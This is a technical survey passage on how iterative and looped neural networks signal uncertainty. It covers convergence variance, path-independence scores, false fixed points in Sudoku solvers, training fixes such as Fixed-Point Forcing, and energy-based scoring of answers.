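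A bell curve makes the effect of noise concrete. If its centre is $\mu$, its variance is $s^2$ and the constant of proportionality is $\eta$, the formula becomes

$$y_{i+1} = \left(1 - \frac{\eta}{s^2}\right) y_i + \frac{\eta}{s^2}\,\mu$$

This is the rule from the start of the section, with $a = 1 - \eta/s^2$. If $\eta$ is 0.5, a variance of 1 gives $a = 0.5$ and a variance of 5 gives $a = 0.9$, which raises the number of iterations from 7 to 44.

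The analogy is weak in one respect, because an autoencoder learns to remove noise from its input, whereas Durasov and colleagues train their network to give the right answer at every iteration, whatever answer it receives as input. A network that did this perfectly would reach its final answer in one step, even on noisy data, because the best prediction for such data is the average.

Their appendix gives a simpler explanation for why successive answers disagree on unfamiliar inputs: training pushes them to agree only where there are data. They trained a tiny network on inputs between 0 and 1, and its five successive answers nearly matched inside that range but varied widely outside it. The size of the variation depended heavily on the network's design and random starting weights, so it is at best a rough guide to how unfamiliar an input is.

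To turn the idea into a number, they take the variance of the successive answers:

$$U = \mathrm{Var}(y_1, y_2, \dots, y_N)$$

For an image, the method computes this for each pixel and averages the results. It requires no change to an existing iterative network.

### Roads, wings and cars

The first test of the measure was on road maps. Over three iterations, a network predicted the distance from each pixel in an aerial photograph to the nearest road. The competing methods used the same basic design without iteration. One was an ensemble of five separately trained networks, and another was dropout, which runs one network five times with different random parts switched off. Both use the spread of the five predictions as the uncertainty.

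In the table, road quality is the overlap between predicted and true roads, with a small allowance for misplaced pixels. The correlations are between uncertainty and error, averaged over large square crops of the images. Times are multiples of the time a single ordinary network takes.

| Method | Quality, RoadTracer | Quality, Massachusetts | Correlation, RoadTracer | Correlation, Massachusetts | Training time | Running time |
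|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 54.3% | 77.8% | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| Dropout | 54.1% | 78.2% | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1 | 5 |
| Ensemble | 60.8% | 78.7% | 0.79 | 0.76 | 5 | 5 |
| Iterative network | 68.6% | 81.1% | 0.75 | 0.87 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Ensemble of iterative networks | 69.1% | 81.3% | 0.79 | 0.77 | 14 | 13.5 |

The variance of three successive answers estimated uncertainty about as well as an ensemble of ordinary networks, with about half the computation, and much better than dropout. The last row separates the benefit of iterating from the benefit of the variance measure. An ensemble of iterative networks drew roads about as well as one iterative network, so the gain in quality came from iterating. The variance measure gave an uncertainty estimate of similar quality to that ensemble's with a fifth of the computation.

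The measure was less useful for spotting unfamiliar images. A network trained on RoadTracer, which mostly shows city centres, was also given the more rural Massachusetts images. The variance separated the two datasets with an AUROC of 0.67, and the ordinary ensemble did no better.

In the second application, networks predicted the air pressure on 1,500 wing profiles and 1,500 cars, along with a summary figure such as drag. Durasov and colleagues set aside the 200 best-performing shapes of each kind as unfamiliar examples and tested whether the uncertainty was higher on them:

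| Method | AUROC, wings | AUROC, cars | Memory | Training time | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Ensemble | 0.88 | 0.90 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Iterative network | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The iterative networks also predicted performance more accurately than the alternatives, especially with few training shapes. They usually converged in significantly fewer iterations on familiar shapes than on unfamiliar ones. A search for better wings used the networks' uncertainty to choose which shapes to simulate next, and it found shapes with higher lift-to-drag ratios.

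A network that predicts drag outputs one number and no probability, so the variance of its successive answers can serve as its uncertainty estimate. A classifier already has a confidence estimate from its softmax. The only classification test, on handwritten digits, compared the variance with ensembles and dropout but not with the network's final softmax confidence, so it does not show whether the variance adds anything to that confidence.

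### Speed and the size of the correction

Although Durasov and colleagues describe the variance as a measure of convergence speed, it also depends on how far the answer moves. Two invented sequences show the difference:

| Successive answers | Variance | Variance without the first answer | Last residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.78, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.066 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.053 | 0.016 | 0.10 |

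The upper sequence settles almost immediately, while the lower one is still changing at the end. The upper one nevertheless has the higher variance, because more of its answers are far from the first one. Without the first answer, the lower sequence has the higher variance.

In the linear rule, the variance is proportional to the square of the starting distance, but the speed does not depend on that distance. Dividing each residual by the one before it removes the effect of distance and, in the linear rule, gives $a$ exactly. In the lower sequence, the residuals are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, with ratios of 0.67 and 0.5. In the upper sequence, they are 0.58, 0.02 and 0, and the first ratio is 0.03.

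The variance can still predict errors because training brings even the first answer close to the truth on most familiar inputs, so a large revision suggests that something about the input is unusual. But the revision may be an improvement. In one of the aerial photographs, trees cover part of a road, and the network misses that part at first and then finds it. The variance there is high even though the final map is correct.

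### Slow for other reasons

A network can also settle slowly because the task has many steps. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained looped versions of the transformer, the type of network used in language models. The task was to track four objects through a series of reorderings and give their current order at each position in the series. They measured convergence time, which is the prediction depth of each position, counted in iterations.

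Answers settled from left to right at a constant speed, and the number of iterations allowed in training determined that speed. Networks trained with one iteration per position settled 1.00 position per iteration. Those trained with half as many iterations settled 2.00, and those trained with a quarter as many settled 4.00. So the last of 32 answers could take about 32 iterations in one network and 16 in another, even when both answers were right. In this task, a late answer mainly reflects its position in the series, and differences in raw convergence time between positions or networks would be weak evidence of uncertainty.

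An iteration count can also be unrelated to the difficulty of the question. Singh (2026), in *The Equilibrium Is the Initialization*, trained an equilibrium model to decide whether one point in a small network of one-way links can be reached from another. The length of the shortest route measures each question's difficulty. Its correlation with the number of solver iterations was 0.009, and 99.9% of runs reached the iteration limit.

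This was because the solver had no useful effect. It moved the state by less than a millionth from its starting point, and giving the decoder the starting state without running the solver produced the same accuracy of 61.8%. The decoder also received the question by a direct route, and a version with only that route reached 61.5%. Singh tested one unusual design on a task it learned poorly, but the same check applies to any iterative network. If replacing the final state with the starting state doesn't change the answers, neither the residual nor the iteration count can be evidence about those answers.

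### The same end from different starts

A different test measures where the computation ends instead of how long it takes. Anil and colleagues call a network path independent on an input if it reaches the same long-run behaviour from any starting state. A contraction always has this property because it has only one fixed point. Most looped networks are not guaranteed to be contractions and may have several fixed points for one input, so the property has to be measured.

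Their asymptotic alignment score does so by swapping end states between inputs:

1. Run the network on input A and input B from the usual start, often all zeros. Call the end states $z_A$ and $z_B$.
2. Run it on A again, but start from $z_B$. Call the new end state $z'_A$. Do the same for B, starting from $z_A$.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of the old and new end states:

$$\text{score}(A) = \frac{z_A \cdot z'_A}{\lVert z_A \rVert\, \lVert z'_A \rVert}$$

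4. Average the scores over all the inputs.

A score of 1 means that the two end states point in the same direction. It is a demanding start, since the network has to abandon the finished solution of another problem. For an even harder test, Anil and colleagues used an optimiser to search for starting states that would lead the network elsewhere:

| Task | Score, usual test | Accuracy, usual start | Score, worst start found | Accuracy, worst start found |
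|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13×13 mazes, path-dependent network | 0.32 | 87% | 0.09 | 0% |
| 13×13 mazes, path-independent network | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 64-bit strings, path-dependent network | 0.62 | 67% | 0.18 | 0% |
| 64-bit strings, path-independent network | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

Across many networks with different depths, solvers and training methods, a higher score went with higher accuracy on a mixture of ordinary and harder problems, provided the networks ran for enough iterations. A further experiment tested whether this link was causal by retraining 12 of the bit-string networks with changes meant to affect path independence. Starting half the training examples from random noise, or varying the number of iterations at random, raised both the score and the accuracy. Penalizing networks for reaching the same end state lowered both. These changes may have affected the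 networks in other ways, but because score and accuracy rose and fell together, the results support a causal link.

A repeated computation can settle only if the architecture allows stable fixed points. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested untrained 12-layer models and found that input injection made stable fixed points possible with most ways of normalising the state. Without input injection, every configuration was unstable. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that, in its stable regime, the fixed point changes with the input but not with small changes to the starting state.

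Path independence and a small residual are different properties. One of Anil and colleagues' maze networks had a path-independence score of 0.99 and solved 99.98% of mazes, yet ordinary iteration led it to a limit cycle rather than a fixed point. A rule that waited for the residual to vanish would never have stopped. In another network, the size of the residual did not indicate accuracy. The network solved over 99.8% of both the small mazes it had trained on and much larger ones, although its average residual was 11.83 on the small mazes and 0.016 on the larger ones.

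The score can also be computed for a single input. In the bit-string networks trained with random starts, inputs the network answered correctly mostly had high scores and those it answered incorrectly mostly had lower ones, on both familiar and longer strings. Anil and colleagues suggest using the score as a check that needs no labels, but they do not compare it with ordinary confidence. The check requires at least one extra run and cannot detect an error that the network reaches from every start, since a wrong fixed point can attract the state as strongly as a right one.

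Zhang and colleagues found the alignment score less useful for comparing networks. They trained 16 copies of a network on each of three tasks and tried to predict from short inputs which copies would succeed on longer ones. The score's correlations with success on the longer inputs were 0.31, −0.66 and 0.21. Whether the answers at all positions had settled in the available iterations predicted success much better, with correlations of 0.83, 0.90 and 0.58. A network can be path independent on short inputs but not on long ones, and Anil and colleagues measured the score partly on the harder problems themselves, so the two studies' results are compatible.

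### An answer that settles while the state keeps moving

The Continuous Thought Machine (Darlow, Regan and colleagues, 2025) is a recurrent network whose state is not supposed to settle. It processes a fixed input for a set number of iterations, called ticks. At each tick it attends to parts of the input, combines the result with the activity of its neurons, and updates each neuron using a small network specific to that neuron, which takes the neuron's recent history as input. The model computes its answer from how strongly pairs of neurons have been active together over all the ticks so far, rather than from the current state alone.

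Every tick produces class probabilities and a certainty, which is one minus the entropy as a share of its maximum:

$$C_t = 1 - \frac{H(p_t)}{\log K}$$

With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a certainty of 0.8 corresponds to an entropy of 1.38, the same as an even choice between four classes. Training averages the losses at two ticks, the one with the lowest loss and the one with the highest certainty. It therefore penalizes confident mistakes but not poor answers at ticks with low certainty.

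With 50 ticks, the network classified 72.5% of ImageNet images correctly. Its certainty reached 0.5 within 20 ticks on every image. It reached 0.8 on about 80% of images, usually in fewer than 10 ticks. Beyond about 15 ticks, the answer from the most certain tick so far was more accurate than the latest answer.

Darlow and colleagues also report that the network is well calibrated without any later adjustment. They measure confidence as the probability of the chosen class, averaged over all ticks so far. A probability that goes 0.20, 0.50, 0.90, 0.95 averages 0.64, while one that goes 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 averages 0.94. Averaging therefore lowers confidence in answers that settle slowly, but it would do this in any network whose probabilities rise over time, whether or not slow answers were more often wrong. When they applied the same average to an older type of recurrent network on CIFAR-10,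 that network was underconfident, so averaging alone does not guarantee calibration.

*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (Hannagan, 2026) examines how the state of the released ImageNet network changes between ticks. Hannagan froze the network's memory at one tick, then repeatedly applied the resulting fixed computation to the state. The state reached a fixed point in 3,055 of 3,072 cases. Near the fixed point, small deviations eventually shrank, typically to 0.15 times their size with each step, although some first grew about threefold. All 3,456 runs from other starting states ended at the same point.

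In normal operation the memory changes at every tick, and the fixed point moves with it. The state was on average 41.4 units from the current tick's fixed point and 5.9 from the previous tick's, so it follows the fixed point one tick behind. The state's residual grows over time, but the predicted class still settles for most images. It differed from the final class for 38% of images at tick 4, 18% at tick 8 and 8% at tick 40.

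Over the ticks, entropy fell from 52% to 5% of its maximum. To find out why certainty rose, Hannagan rescaled the logits to the same overall size at every tick. This removed nearly all of the fall, and entropy stayed between 3% and 12% from the start. Certainty therefore rises largely because the logits get bigger. For example, doubling logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 raises confidence from 0.66 to 0.86 without any new evidence about the classes.

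In another experiment, Hannagan froze the network's state after tick 4 and let the memory keep accumulating that same state until tick 50. The network became very confident by counting the same evidence repeatedly, and its entropy fell to 2.2% of the maximum, even lower than in the normal network. But its accuracy dropped from 73% to 28%.

This condition was artificial, and certainty may still be useful in normal operation. At a given tick, the network may be more certain about some images than others, and those differences may track errors. But a rise in certainty from one tick to the next is weak evidence that the answer has improved. The finding comes from one trained network. In two smaller ones, movement of the state did help lower entropy during the early ticks.

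### Stopping when no improvement is expected

The systems above read a signal from a computation that had another purpose. Kallel, Tölle and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce*, instead train a classifier to improve its answer step by step and to predict how much improvement is left. Their method, Reinforced Iterative Classification, uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and learns from rewards. An action here is a complete list of class probabilities. The first list gives every class an equal share, and each step earns a reward equal to the change in the log probability of the right class $y$:

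$$r_t = \log p_t(y) - \log p_{t-1}(y)$$

If the probability of the right class goes from 0.10 to 0.40, then to 0.80 and then to 0.70, the rewards are 1.39, 0.69 and −0.13. They add up to $\log 7$, or 1.95, because the probability has risen sevenfold. Each reward has 0.8 times the weight of the one before, so the network has to be reasonably good at every step, not only at the end.

A second output, called the critic, learns to estimate the rewards still to come. In use, the network continues while this estimate is positive and otherwise returns its current answer. Kallel and colleagues prove that for an ideal critic the estimate equals

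$$V_t = D_t - \mathbb{E}[D_{\text{later}}]$$

where $D_t$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true class probabilities and the current ones, and $D_{\text{later}}$ is the same quantity after a random number of further steps. Noise in the data cancels out. For a photograph that could equally well show a horse or a cow, an entropy threshold would demand more computation at every step. The critic's estimate falls to zero once the network gives each class 0.5, because there is nothing left to gain. This is the quantity that a confidence threshold was missing in the earlier two-exit example.

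The table compares the method with an ordinary classifier and with PonderNet, an earlier recurrent network that learns a probability of stopping at each step. ImageWoof contains similar-looking dog breeds, and the noisy version of CIFAR-10 has wrong labels on 40% of its training images. The reinforced classifier can either return its average prediction at each step or sample from a distribution around it.

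| Method | ImageWoof: accuracy | ECE | CIFAR-10: accuracy | ECE | Noisy CIFAR-10: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 82.1% | 0.085 | 88.6% | 0.049 | 75.4% | 0.176 |
| PonderNet | 82.8% | 0.087 | 89.0% | 0.049 | 77.3% | 0.195 |
| Reinforced, average | 85.3% | 0.038 | 92.6% | 0.030 | 73.6% | 0.284 |
| Reinforced, sampled | 82.8% | 0.017 | 89.0% | 0.030 | 64.1% | 0.051 |

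PonderNet used the same recurrent module and was no better calibrated than the ordinary classifier, so repeated refinement alone does not improve calibration. Kallel and colleagues attribute their improvement to training by reward, under which confidence rises more slowly than accuracy. When many labels were wrong, however, their method's average prediction was less accurate and worse calibrated than the ordinary classifier's. Calibration also deteriorated on several datasets when the researchers chose the final version of the network by its accuracy instead of its loss. Training took about ten times as long.

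On ImageWoof, the number of steps varied with the difficulty of the image, measured by how many of five ordinary classifiers got it right. The network stopped early on easy images and took more steps on images of intermediate difficulty, where the extra steps helped. It also stopped early on hard images, because the critic predicted that further steps would make the answer worse. Overall, the network used more steps on images it got right than on those it got wrong.

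Durasov and colleagues would predict the opposite, because their computation ends for a different reason. Their networks run for a fixed number of iterations, so slow convergence can indicate a difficult input. A critic ends the computation when it predicts no further gain, which happens both when the answer is already good and when the network cannot improve a bad one.

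## Settled but wrong answers, and energy scores

A network that has settled at a fixed point may still have the wrong answer. How often this happens depends on whether training makes right answers stable and wrong ones unstable. Small recursive puzzle solvers are convenient for testing this because a proper Sudoku has exactly one solution. Most experiments below use Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard 9×9 puzzles, and count an answer as right only if every cell is right.

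### False fixed points in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model was trained with a shortcut that assumes stability. Exact training would trace each parameter's effect on the answer back through every iteration, but Wang and colleagues traced it only through the latest one. To justify this, they assumed that the network stops updating its state once it has found the answer, so that $z^* = F(z^*, x)$, where $F$ is one full iteration. Differentiating both sides with respect to the parameters $\theta$ gives

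$$\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial \theta} = (I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta}$$

where $J$ describes how a small change in one state alters the next. The shortcut treats $(I - J)^{-1}$ as 1. In the one-number rule $z_{t+1} = a z_t + b$, $J$ is simply $a$, and the true effect of $b$ on the fixed point is $1/(1-a)$. That is 1.11 if $a$ is 0.1, so the shortcut is nearly right, but 10 if $a$ is 0.9.

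Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested whether the trained network stays at the solution once it finds it. It did on the very hard puzzles. They then took completed grids and blanked out a single row or a single cell. The network stayed stable on only about 75% of these puzzles, and on many it found the right digits within an iteration or two and then replaced them with wrong ones. It failed to solve a few puzzles with one blank cell at any iteration, which is possible because it rewrites the whole grid at each iteration, including the digits it was given.

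Ren and Liu attribute the failures on easy puzzles to the combination of the shortcut, which trains each iteration separately to reach the solution from wherever it starts, and the training puzzles, which are all extremely hard. Nearly finished grids therefore appear only late in training, once the network's early iterations are good enough to produce them, so the network gets little training in leaving them unchanged. To test this, they added an easier copy of every training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in. The failures on easy puzzles disappeared, and accuracy on the hard ones rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

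On hard puzzles the network can have the opposite fault and settle on a wrong answer. Its loss averaged over many puzzles falls smoothly with each iteration, which looks like gradual refinement. But on a single puzzle, the loss usually drops a little and stays level for many iterations before falling suddenly to zero, if it ever does. Ren and Liu plotted the state's path in two dimensions and found that in some failures it wandered or oscillated, while in others it converged to a fixed point whose grid was wrong. Some successful runs also spent many iterations near a false fixed point before jumping to the correct one.

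For one such puzzle, Ren and Liu started the network from many different states around its true and false fixed points, and it moved towards whichever was closer. It reached the solution in one or two iterations when it started near the true one, but got stuck for a long time or for good when it started near the false one. The network normally begins every puzzle from the same state, so they describe it as guessing, because its success depends partly on which fixed points happen to lie near that state.

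They also looked for something that might hold the state in place. For a grid $\hat y$, they counted the repeated digits:

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat y) = \sum_{u}\sum_{d=1}^{9} \max\big(n_{u,d} - 1,\; 0\big)$$

Here $u$ runs over all rows, columns and boxes, and $n_{u,d}$ is how often digit $d$ occurs in $u$. A legal grid scores zero. In the miniature Sudoku from the first section, the grid at iteration 2 has a 4 in the last blank instead of a 2, and it scores 3. The score had a shallow minimum around the false fixed point. On the straight path from there to the true fixed point, it rose slightly before falling to zero, so a process that only reduced conflicts would get stuck. Ren and Liu do not claim that the network minimises this score. Their pictures come from individual puzzles, so they show that false fixed points exist but not what share of the failures they cause.

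### Failures that are still moving

The share of wrong answers that settle affects how useful stability is as a signal. If most failures settle, a stable state is little evidence that the answer is right, but if most keep changing, continued change is a warning that the answer may be wrong.

When the Tiny Recursive Model fails to solve a Sudoku, its answer usually keeps changing. The model normally stops after 16 steps, but in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran three trained versions for 512 steps on 1,000 hard Sudokus. Two use attention to pass information between cells, and the third uses a simpler fixed mixing layer. They count a puzzle as solved from the first step at which the whole grid is right.

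| Network | Solved by step 16 | Solved by step 512 | Share of step-16 failures solved later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, first version | 59.2% | 87.5% | 69% |
| Attention, second version | 52.1% | 72.6% | 43% |
| Fixed mixing | 74.4% | 91.9% | 68% |

So in two of the three networks, more than two thirds of the apparent failures were unfinished computations. Solutions also lasted once found. The first attention network solved 875 puzzles and kept its solution to 859 of them. It lost its solution to the other 16 but had recovered it by step 512.

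On puzzles that the first attention network solved late, its working state changed by about the same amount at every step until it found the solution, and shortly afterwards the change per step fell by more than a factor of ten. At step 16, the typical change was 2.5% of the state's size on puzzles it had already solved and 76% on those it would solve later. On puzzles it never solved, the state was still changing at step 512. A settled state was therefore a good sign of a right answer in these networks. A state that was still changing at step 16 was harder to interpret, because it looked much the same whether or not the network would eventually solve the puzzle.

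The network settles even though it is not a contraction. At every state that Krishna and colleagues examined, some small disturbance would have grown at the next step, by a factor of about 27 at the solved states of the first attention network. At those solved states, disturbances along the direction in which the state was already moving shrank to roughly 0.3 of their size, and random disturbances confined to the working state shrank to about 0.02. Banach's theorem guarantees a single fixed point only for contractions, so it does not rule out false fixed points here.

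Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, report that the same kind of model does get trapped. They ran Tiny Recursive Models for 6,400 steps and used a checker to detect any valid answer along the way. Accuracy rose from 86.0% to 98.2% on Sudoku-Extreme but stayed at 91.6% on a set of hard mazes. They attribute the persistent failures to incorrect attractors, meaning patterns of behaviour that draw in nearby states. They also used computer-assisted proofs to show that, in separately trained solvers for 4×4 Sudokus, changing the numerical encoding of the puzzle can make an incorrect attracting fixed point disappear.

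The two accounts are compatible. Most Sudoku failures in both studies were unfinished, and those that remain after hundreds of steps could be trapped without having reached a fixed point. A repeating cycle also attracts nearby states, and a state caught in one would keep moving indefinitely. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that 512 steps cannot show where the unsolved puzzles would end up.

### What happens when settling triggers the stop

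A network that stops when its residual is small can settle on a wrong answer, and how often it does so can be measured. The Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), a looped solver with 7 million parameters, uses this stopping rule. Park and Rusch (2026) found in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* that it eventually stopped on every puzzle in Sudoku-Extreme and that 8.9% of its answers were wrong. Because it always settled, settling could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, although the time it took might have. FPRM may settle on wrong answers partly because it shortens its steps to damp oscillations, which also makes the residual smaller.

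Park and Rusch propose a different network, the Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR), in which part of the state can move without affecting the answer. It treats the numbers that describe each cell as pairs, and rotating all of a cell's pairs by the same angle makes no difference to the output. Its residual ignores such rotations:

$$r(z) = \min_{g}\, \frac{\lVert F(z, x) - g \cdot z \rVert}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

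where $g$ is any choice of one angle per cell. Suppose a pair goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) to (−1, 0). An ordinary residual registers a change of 1.41 each time and would never allow a stop, while this one registers zero.

On Sudoku-Extreme, QRR stopped on 98.0% of the puzzles within 35,000 steps, and only 0.1% of those answers were wrong. Its overall accuracy was 97.9%, almost exactly the share of puzzles on which it stopped with the right answer, so its answers to nearly all the puzzles on which it failed to settle must have been wrong. Settling therefore separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. QRR also stopped sooner, after a median of 27 steps instead of 122.

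The advantage was much smaller on mazes with a single route, where 1.5% of QRR's stops and 1.8% of FPRM's were wrong. In another variant, Park and Rusch allowed only one shared angle for the whole grid. That network solved 91.3% of the Sudokus but never met its stopping condition, which shows that an answer can be right without having settled.

### Time to a solution and the difficulty of the puzzle

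If slow settling reflects uncertainty, harder puzzles should take more steps. Krishna and colleagues checked this with the difficulty rating that comes with each Sudoku, which is the number of times a conventional solving program has to backtrack. For the first attention network, the ratings were as follows:

| Outcome | Puzzles | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by step 16 | 592 | 27 |
| Solved between steps 17 and 512 | 283 | 24 |
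| Never solved | 125 | 20 |

The puzzles it never solved were, if anything, the easiest. Among the solved ones, the rank correlation between rating and the step of the first solution was −0.097, so puzzles with higher ratings were solved very slightly sooner. The network with fixed mixing had almost the same correlation, −0.105, but its rate of unsolved puzzles had no clear relation to rating.

These correlations concern the step at which the network first reaches the right answer, not the step at which it would halt, though its state settles soon after a solution. They also cover a narrow range of difficulty, because all 1,000 puzzles come from one list of exceptionally hard Sudokus. On easy Sudokus, the same kind of network usually finished within a few steps. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* likewise reports that its network solved harder Sudokus by using more steps.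 The number of steps can therefore distinguish easy puzzles from very hard ones even if it is useless for ranking the very hard ones. The difficulty rating may be part of the problem, since a puzzle that forces a search program to backtrack is not necessarily hard for a neural network.

### Training on the network's own mistakes

The clearest evidence that training determines what settling means comes from a single design trained in two ways. Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Reasoning Models*, started from a flow model, a network that turns random noise into an answer in small steps. During training, it sees a blend of noise $\varepsilon$ and the true solution $y$,

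$$x_t = (1 - t)\,\varepsilon + t\,y$$

and learns to predict the full solution from it, where $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (pure solution). They then gave the network its own previous prediction $s$ as an extra input, which is known as self-conditioning. With the blend held fixed, this makes a looped network whose state is a readable answer:

$$s^{(k+1)} = D\big(x_t, c, s^{(k)}\big)$$

Here $D$ is the network and $c$ contains the puzzle's given digits.

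During training, such a network usually receives a previous prediction made in a single pass over a blend that contains the true solution. In use, it receives the result of many passes, including any errors they have accumulated. The network has not learned to discount those errors, so a confident mistake in one pass reinforces the same mistake in the next. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias.

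An invented example shows how this can look like success. Suppose a cell should contain a 3, and the network is torn between 3 and 7:

| Pass | Probability of 7 | Probability of 3 | Change since last pass | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | – | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 3.22 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 4.61 |

The fourth column is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive predictions, which Helbling and colleagues use as a residual. It shrinks at every pass, while the loss on the correct digit grows. Their self-conditioned network behaved like this on average on Sudoku-Extreme, where its residual had a type-2 AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance.

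Their remedy, Fixed-Point Forcing, changes only where the extra input comes from:

1. Choose a random point $t$ at which to train the network, and a random earlier starting point.
2. Run the network from the starting point to $t$ exactly as in normal use, feeding its predictions back each time.
3. Give the final prediction to the network as its extra input, without tracing gradients through the run that produced it.
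4. Train on the usual blend $x_t$ with the usual cross-entropy loss.

The network thus practises correcting the mistakes it actually makes. The table gives the share of puzzles solved, averaged over three training runs. Zebra puzzles are logic problems about who lives in which house.

| Training | Sudoku-Extreme | Zebra puzzles | Mazes with one route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow model alone | 13.1% | 62.3% | 77.6% |
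| With self-conditioning | 32.6% | 36.9% | 96.2% |
| With Fixed-Point Forcing | 99.2% | 99.9% | 98.0% |

On Sudoku-Extreme, the AUROC of the residual rose from 0.50 to 1.00. The architecture and loss were unchanged, so whether a small residual is a worthless or an almost perfect sign of correctness can depend on the states the network met in training. However, Fixed-Point Forcing adds a second stage of training to an already trained self-conditioned network, and this extra training may account for some of the gain in accuracy. The perfect AUROC is also weak evidence, because the network solved 99.2% of the 1,000 test puzzles and left only about eight wrong answers to detect. Helbling and colleagues describe convergence as a sign of success, not a certificate.

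### A loss for settling at the wrong time

Fixed-Point Forcing makes settling informative indirectly. Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, train for it directly by adding a loss that penalises a network for settling on a wrong answer and for failing to settle on a right one. They first measure the average relative change in the state over the last $H$ steps of a stretch of $n$ steps:

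$$r_n = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{t=n-H+1}^{n} \frac{\lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert}{\lVert z_{t-1} \rVert}$$

A logistic function $\sigma$ converts this residual into a score between 0 and 1,

$$p_n = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\delta - r_n}{\kappa}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the residual at which the network counts as settled and $\kappa$ sets how sharp the boundary is. The convergence loss is then the cross-entropy between this score and the correctness of the answer:

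$$L_{\text{conv}} = \begin{cases} -\log p_n & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\log(1 - p_n) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, a residual of 0.02 gives a score of 0.95. The loss is then 0.05 if the answer is right and 3.05 if it is wrong. A residual of 0.10 gives a score of 0.007, and the loss is 5.01 if the answer is right and almost zero if it is wrong. The residual thus replaces a halting gate without adding parameters.

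On Sudoku-Extreme, the network solved 98.96% of puzzles with this loss, 45.32% without it, and 92.42% with a conventional halting gate in its place. The network therefore needed some training signal about when to stop, and this one worked better than a gate. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of stability on accuracy, because training also uses the residual to decide when to leave a puzzle. Without the loss, the network can leave puzzles it has not solved. With the loss, right answers ended with small residuals, and wrong ones tended to keep changing. Chen and colleagues point out that a run can still settle on a wrong answer, and they use a second signal for those cases.

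### Energy as a score for an answer

An energy function $E(y; x)$ assigns a single number to a candidate answer $y$ for an input $x$, and training is meant to make that number low when the two fit together. It can serve two purposes. Its value is a score, and its slope shows how to change the answer to improve the score. Moving a short distance downhill gives the update

$$y_{t+1} = y_t - \alpha\, \nabla_y E(y_t; x)$$

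where $\alpha$ is the step size. If the energy is $(y-6)^2/2$ and the step size is 0.5, this becomes $y_{t+1} = 0.5\,y_t + 3$, the rule that went 0, 3, 4.5, 5.25 in the previous section. The energy along the way is 18, 4.5, 1.1 and 0.3.

Suppose the energy also has a shallower valley at $y = 1$, where its lowest value is 2. A descent that starts nearby will end there with a slope and residual of zero, just as it would at $y = 6$. But the energy is 2 at $y = 1$ and 0 at $y = 6$, so an energy score could distinguish the two settled answers. This helps only if the function has learned to put wrong answers in the shallower valleys.

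Energy-Based Transformers, which Gladstone and colleagues introduced in 2025, apply this idea to a network's predictions. The network assigns an energy to a candidate prediction, then adjusts the prediction to lower that energy. Two earlier systems for algorithmic problems, IREM and IRED, also searched over candidate solutions in this way. Energy-Based Reasoners instead define the energy over the hidden state, $E(z; x)$. Each iteration moves the state toward lower energy, with some added noise, and a separate output layer decodes the resulting state into an answer.

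An Energy-Based Reasoner with 1.8 million parameters solved 99.4% of Sudoku-Extreme in a single run. To measure how much the energy contributed, Chen and colleagues replaced the downhill step with an ordinary learned block and kept the rest of their training method, and accuracy fell from 98.96% to 60.05%. But a Tiny Recursive Model with a few times as many parameters reaches 87.4% without energy, so energy is not essential for solving these puzzles.

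Runs that ended in a right answer had lower final energy than those that ended in a wrong one. When several runs on the same puzzle gave different answers, the one with the lowest energy was right more often than the one that had settled most completely. Choosing by energy worked nearly as well as choosing with knowledge of the solution, and with five runs it reduced the basic version's error rate from 1.04% to 0.21%.

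This relation between energy and correctness is an experimental result, because the training loss doesn't compare the energies of right and wrong answers. The loss rewards descents that end in right answers and settle only there. It also doesn't fix the overall energy level. Adding 10 to the energy of every state for one puzzle would change neither the slopes nor the ranking of that puzzle's answers, but it would make them all look worse compared with answers to other puzzles. Using energy to rank answers to one input is therefore better justified than using it as a general threshold for trust.

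### An energy probe that reduces to softmax

Predictive coding networks, which take their inspiration from the brain, allow a direct comparison between energy and ordinary confidence. In addition to the usual layers from input to output, such a network has connections that run the other way and predict each layer's state from the layer above. In the kind that Cacioli studied, the energy for an input $x$, states $z_1$ to $z_L$ and class $y$ is

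$$E(x, z, y) = \sum_{l=1}^{L-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\overline{\lVert z_l - g_l(z_{l+1}) \rVert^2} + \mathrm{CE}(z_L, y)$$

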